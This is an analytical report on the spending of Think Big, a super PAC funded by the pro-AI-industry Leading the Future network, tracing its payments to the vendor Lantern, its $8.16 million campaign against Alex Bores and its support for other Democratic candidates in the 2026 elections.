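Think Big closed 2025 with $5,381,648, about 98 per cent of what it had raised. By 3 March 2026 it had paid more than that to Lantern, the company behind its first ad. An appendix to the Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) dates every payment to Lantern up to 10 April. These are the ones from January:

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
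| 5 January | Agency deposit fee, research | $52,650 |
| 8 January | Research | $13,525 |
| 15 January | Community media engagement | $40,025 |
| 23 January | Strategy consulting | $20,025 |
| 23 January | Cable, digital and print advertising | $326,002 |
| 29 January | Polling | $266,025 |
| 29 January | Direct mail | $81,648 |
| 30 January | Text messages | $60,000 |
| 30 January | Digital advertising | $124,772 |
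| **Total** | | **$984,672** |

Think Big spent more than eight times as much in January 2026 as in all of 2025. It made the first research payment five days after the year-end report's cut-off, and on 23 January it spent $326,002 on the second round of ads against Alex Bores. When the report came out on 30 January, its cash figure was a month old and, unless Leading the Future had already sent more money, almost $1 million too high.

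By late April the committee had spent $6,715,802 since its founding, of which $4,988,061 was independent expenditures. The other $1,727,741 was operating costs, a category in which it had reported $3 for 2025. Polling accounted for about $600,000 of this, and three payments for "texting services" for about the same again. (The total is slightly low, because the operating costs stop at 31 March while the independent expenditures run to the end of April.)

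Nearly all of the advertising up to that point went into three races. The Campaign Legal Center counted more than $2.4 million spent against Bores. Transformer lists $1.43 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. and $1.14 million for Melissa Bean, both running in Democratic primaries in Illinois. The total is about $4.97 million.

### Leading the Future refills the account

Think Big could spend its balance this quickly because the lead committee, Leading the Future, kept replacing it. Axios reported that Leading the Future gave it another $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported $10 million in the second. After the second-quarter gifts to its party committees, Leading the Future still had $31.5 million. Its balance was therefore a better guide to what Think Big could spend than Think Big's own balance.

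Transformer gives these totals, which cover the committee's whole life:

| Item | Amount | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $25.03 million | 14 October 2026 |
| From Leading the Future | $24.5 million | 14 October 2026 |
| From Ron Conway | $500,000 | 14 October 2026 |
| Spent | $23.09 million | 14 October 2026 |
| Cash | $1.94 million | 14 October 2026 |
| Independent expenditures | $18.79 million | 1 December 2026 |

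Conway's October 2025 gift is still the only large contribution from anyone other than Leading the Future. It made up 9 per cent of receipts in the first report and 2 per cent a year later.

Think Big must have spent at least $4.3 million on things other than ads, even if it had paid for all $18.79 million of its independent expenditures by 14 October. The spending figures have different end dates, so they give only a minimum.

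Koltai's (2026) Bellingcat investigation, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, puts Leading the Future's gifts to Think Big at $20 million. That matches the transfers up to June but seems to leave out a further $4.5 million. Koltai also writes that the network received $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. The Campaign Legal Center uses the same figure and lists the donations behind it: $50 million from the firm, $25 million from each founder and $25 million from the Brockmans. That counts the firm's $50 million twice, once under the firm and again under its founders, so the real total is about $75 million. The mistake is harder to spot because the network announced the same figure, $125 million, in January.

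The next report, covering 15 October to 23 November, was due on 3 December. MAGA Inc. (2026), a super PAC that supports Donald Trump, filed its report on that day. Think Big's report should show whether it spent its remaining $1.94 million on the general election and whether Leading the Future gave it more money.

### The campaign against Bores

Bores was the only candidate Think Big paid to attack in 2025. Its treasurer, Josh Vlasto, had said that Bores was "not the last", but as of 1 December 2026 Transformer listed no spending against anyone else. It listed $8.16 million against Bores, 43 per cent of the committee's independent expenditures.

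Most of the spending on the race came late. In its 14 February notice, Think Big reported spending $1.22 million on the race in 2026. On 22 May, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, listed the total as $3.7 million. By 10 June, 13 days before the primary, Think Big was reporting $6.47 million.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported for Fortune that super PACs favouring AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting Bores, against $8 million opposing him. The best known of these groups belong to Public First Action, a nonprofit that has received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic. Like Leading the Future's network, its network has one super PAC for Democratic races and another for Republican ones. According to a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the two networks differ less on policy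 than their ads suggest, since both want some guardrails and they disagree most over whether a single federal standard should override state laws.

The Intercept counted $21.3 million spent for and against Bores, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Intercept's count covers only the two main networks, while Fortune's includes other groups that favour regulation, which probably explains why the totals differ.

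Micah Lasher defeated Bores, Think Big's target, in the primary on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote. No AI group had spent heavily to elect Lasher, though Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had spent $10 million supporting him. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". He had co-sponsored Bores's AI safety bill and, as Rogelberg notes, promised to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation.

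Leading the Future did not publicly claim credit. When Axios asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Bores told The Intercept that he thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, went further, telling Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved and that the backlash had carried him to within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Calvin is on Bores's side of the debate. A little-known candidate may also gain support over eight months of campaigning without any backlash, and Bores had $19 million of advertising supporting him. Lasher was the favourite from the start and was also well funded, so the result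 can't show whether Think Big's ads hurt Bores, helped him or made no difference.

Winning may have been only part of the aim. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that such spending is also a signal to other politicians, as Encode AI's Adam Billen had said about the first ad. If so, the vote count is a poor measure of what Think Big got for its $8.16 million. It would be better to count the legislators who decided not to write a bill like Bores's, though campaign finance reports can't provide that number.

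### Support for other Democrats

The year-end report recorded one negative ad and no spending in favour of anyone. Think Big went on to spend $10.6 million supporting 16 Democrats, more than it spent against Bores. Transformer's figures for the largest races are:

| Candidate | District | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | New York 12th | Opposed | $8.16 million |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | Illinois 2nd | Supported | $1.43 million |
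| Melissa Bean | Illinois 8th | Supported | $1.14 million |
| Ben McAdams | Utah 1st | Supported | $1.13 million |
| Ritchie Torres | New York 15th | Supported | $1.12 million |
| Joseph Morelle | New York 25th | Supported | $985,529 |
| Daniel Koh | Massachusetts 6th | Supported | $705,313 |
| Ten others | | Supported | $4.13 million |

Of the two Illinois candidates, Jackson lost his primary and Bean won hers, according to Guardrails Alliance (2026), an advocacy group's spending tracker. McAdams was the Democratic candidate in Utah in November. Think Big spent quickly once it entered a race. Its spending for Torres began with about $338,000 on 22 May and had passed $1 million by 10 June. That day it filed a notice covering $1.24 million on four candidates, ten times what it spent in all of 2025.

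Eleven of the 16 candidates it supported, including Torres and Morelle, were sitting members of the House. Kovacevich says AI groups in general mostly back incumbents, who nearly always win. A high success rate among these candidates would therefore be weak evidence that the ads worked. The spending might still benefit the donors, since a member of Congress who would have won anyway can be grateful for the help.

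Think Big's first ad was also unusual because it was about AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns in the midterms and found that ads from both AI networks often did not mention AI. A Think Big ad for McAdams stressed that he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission, the Republican committee in the same network, promoted Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Super PACs funded by Public First Action also changed what they said about Trump to suit the audience.

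Polling suggests a reason for the ads to avoid AI. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 per cent of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and in a Blue Rose Research survey the issue ranked only 29th of 39 in importance. An ad praising a candidate's friendliness to the AI industry would have reminded voters of something most of them disliked, while an ad about Trump could appeal directly to the party's voters.

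By autumn the network was also being careful about where it spent. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis in The Intercept, describes AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future's network had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, while reporting $34 million in cash. Think Big held less than $2 million of its own in mid-October, so any large late spending would have needed another transfer.

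Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. Think Big was not involved in those races.

### The payments dated 27 February

On 21 August Think Big reported new spending in support of Daniel Koh, a Democrat running for Congress in Massachusetts. Three of the entries have a payment date of 27 February, almost six months earlier:

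| Purpose | Amount | Date the ads went out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mail | $215,803.23 | 21 or 22 August |
| Television advertising | $100,000.00 | 21 or 22 August |
| Digital advertising | $195,000.00 | 21 August |
| **Total** | **$510,803.23** | |

A gap of a few weeks between payment and broadcast is normal, because the ad has to be made and the airtime booked. Think Big paid for ads supporting Morelle a week before they ran, and its July notice for Marilyn Strickland, a congresswoman from Washington state, includes a production cost from about four weeks earlier. A six-month gap is much longer, and the Campaign Legal Center's list of payments to Lantern includes none for mail, television or digital advertising on 27 February.

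It does include three payments that day for "texting services", one of $200,000 and two of $200,012, all classed as overhead. They add up to $600,024, about $89,000 more than the $510,803. The most likely explanation is that Think Big paid Lantern in advance, either for text messages Lantern never sent or under a loose description, and in August applied most of the money to Koh. Lantern seems to have taken deposits, since the first payment in January was partly for an "agency deposit fee".

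This is an inference from the dates and totals, and neither document links the two sets of payments. The individual amounts and stated purposes differ. The February date in the August notice could also be a clerical error, although it would be a coincidence for a mistaken date to fall on the one day when Think Big paid Lantern three large round sums. Think Big is less likely to have planned the whole Koh campaign in February, because it would then have had little reason to describe mail and television as texting.

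If the money was an advance, the committee's early overhead was lower than it looked. Taking $510,803 out of operating costs would reduce them from 26 per cent of spending by late April to about 18 per cent. The public also could not have told from the February entries which race the money would go to, because Think Big may not have decided yet. Anyone adding the operating costs in its monthly reports to the independent expenditures in its notices could count the money twice, unless Think Big corrected the earlier entries.

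The August notice also lists a second contractor, Manhattan Strategies LLC, which has an address on Third Avenue in New York and received $650 for media production. Until late April, all of Think Big's independent expenditures had gone to Lantern.
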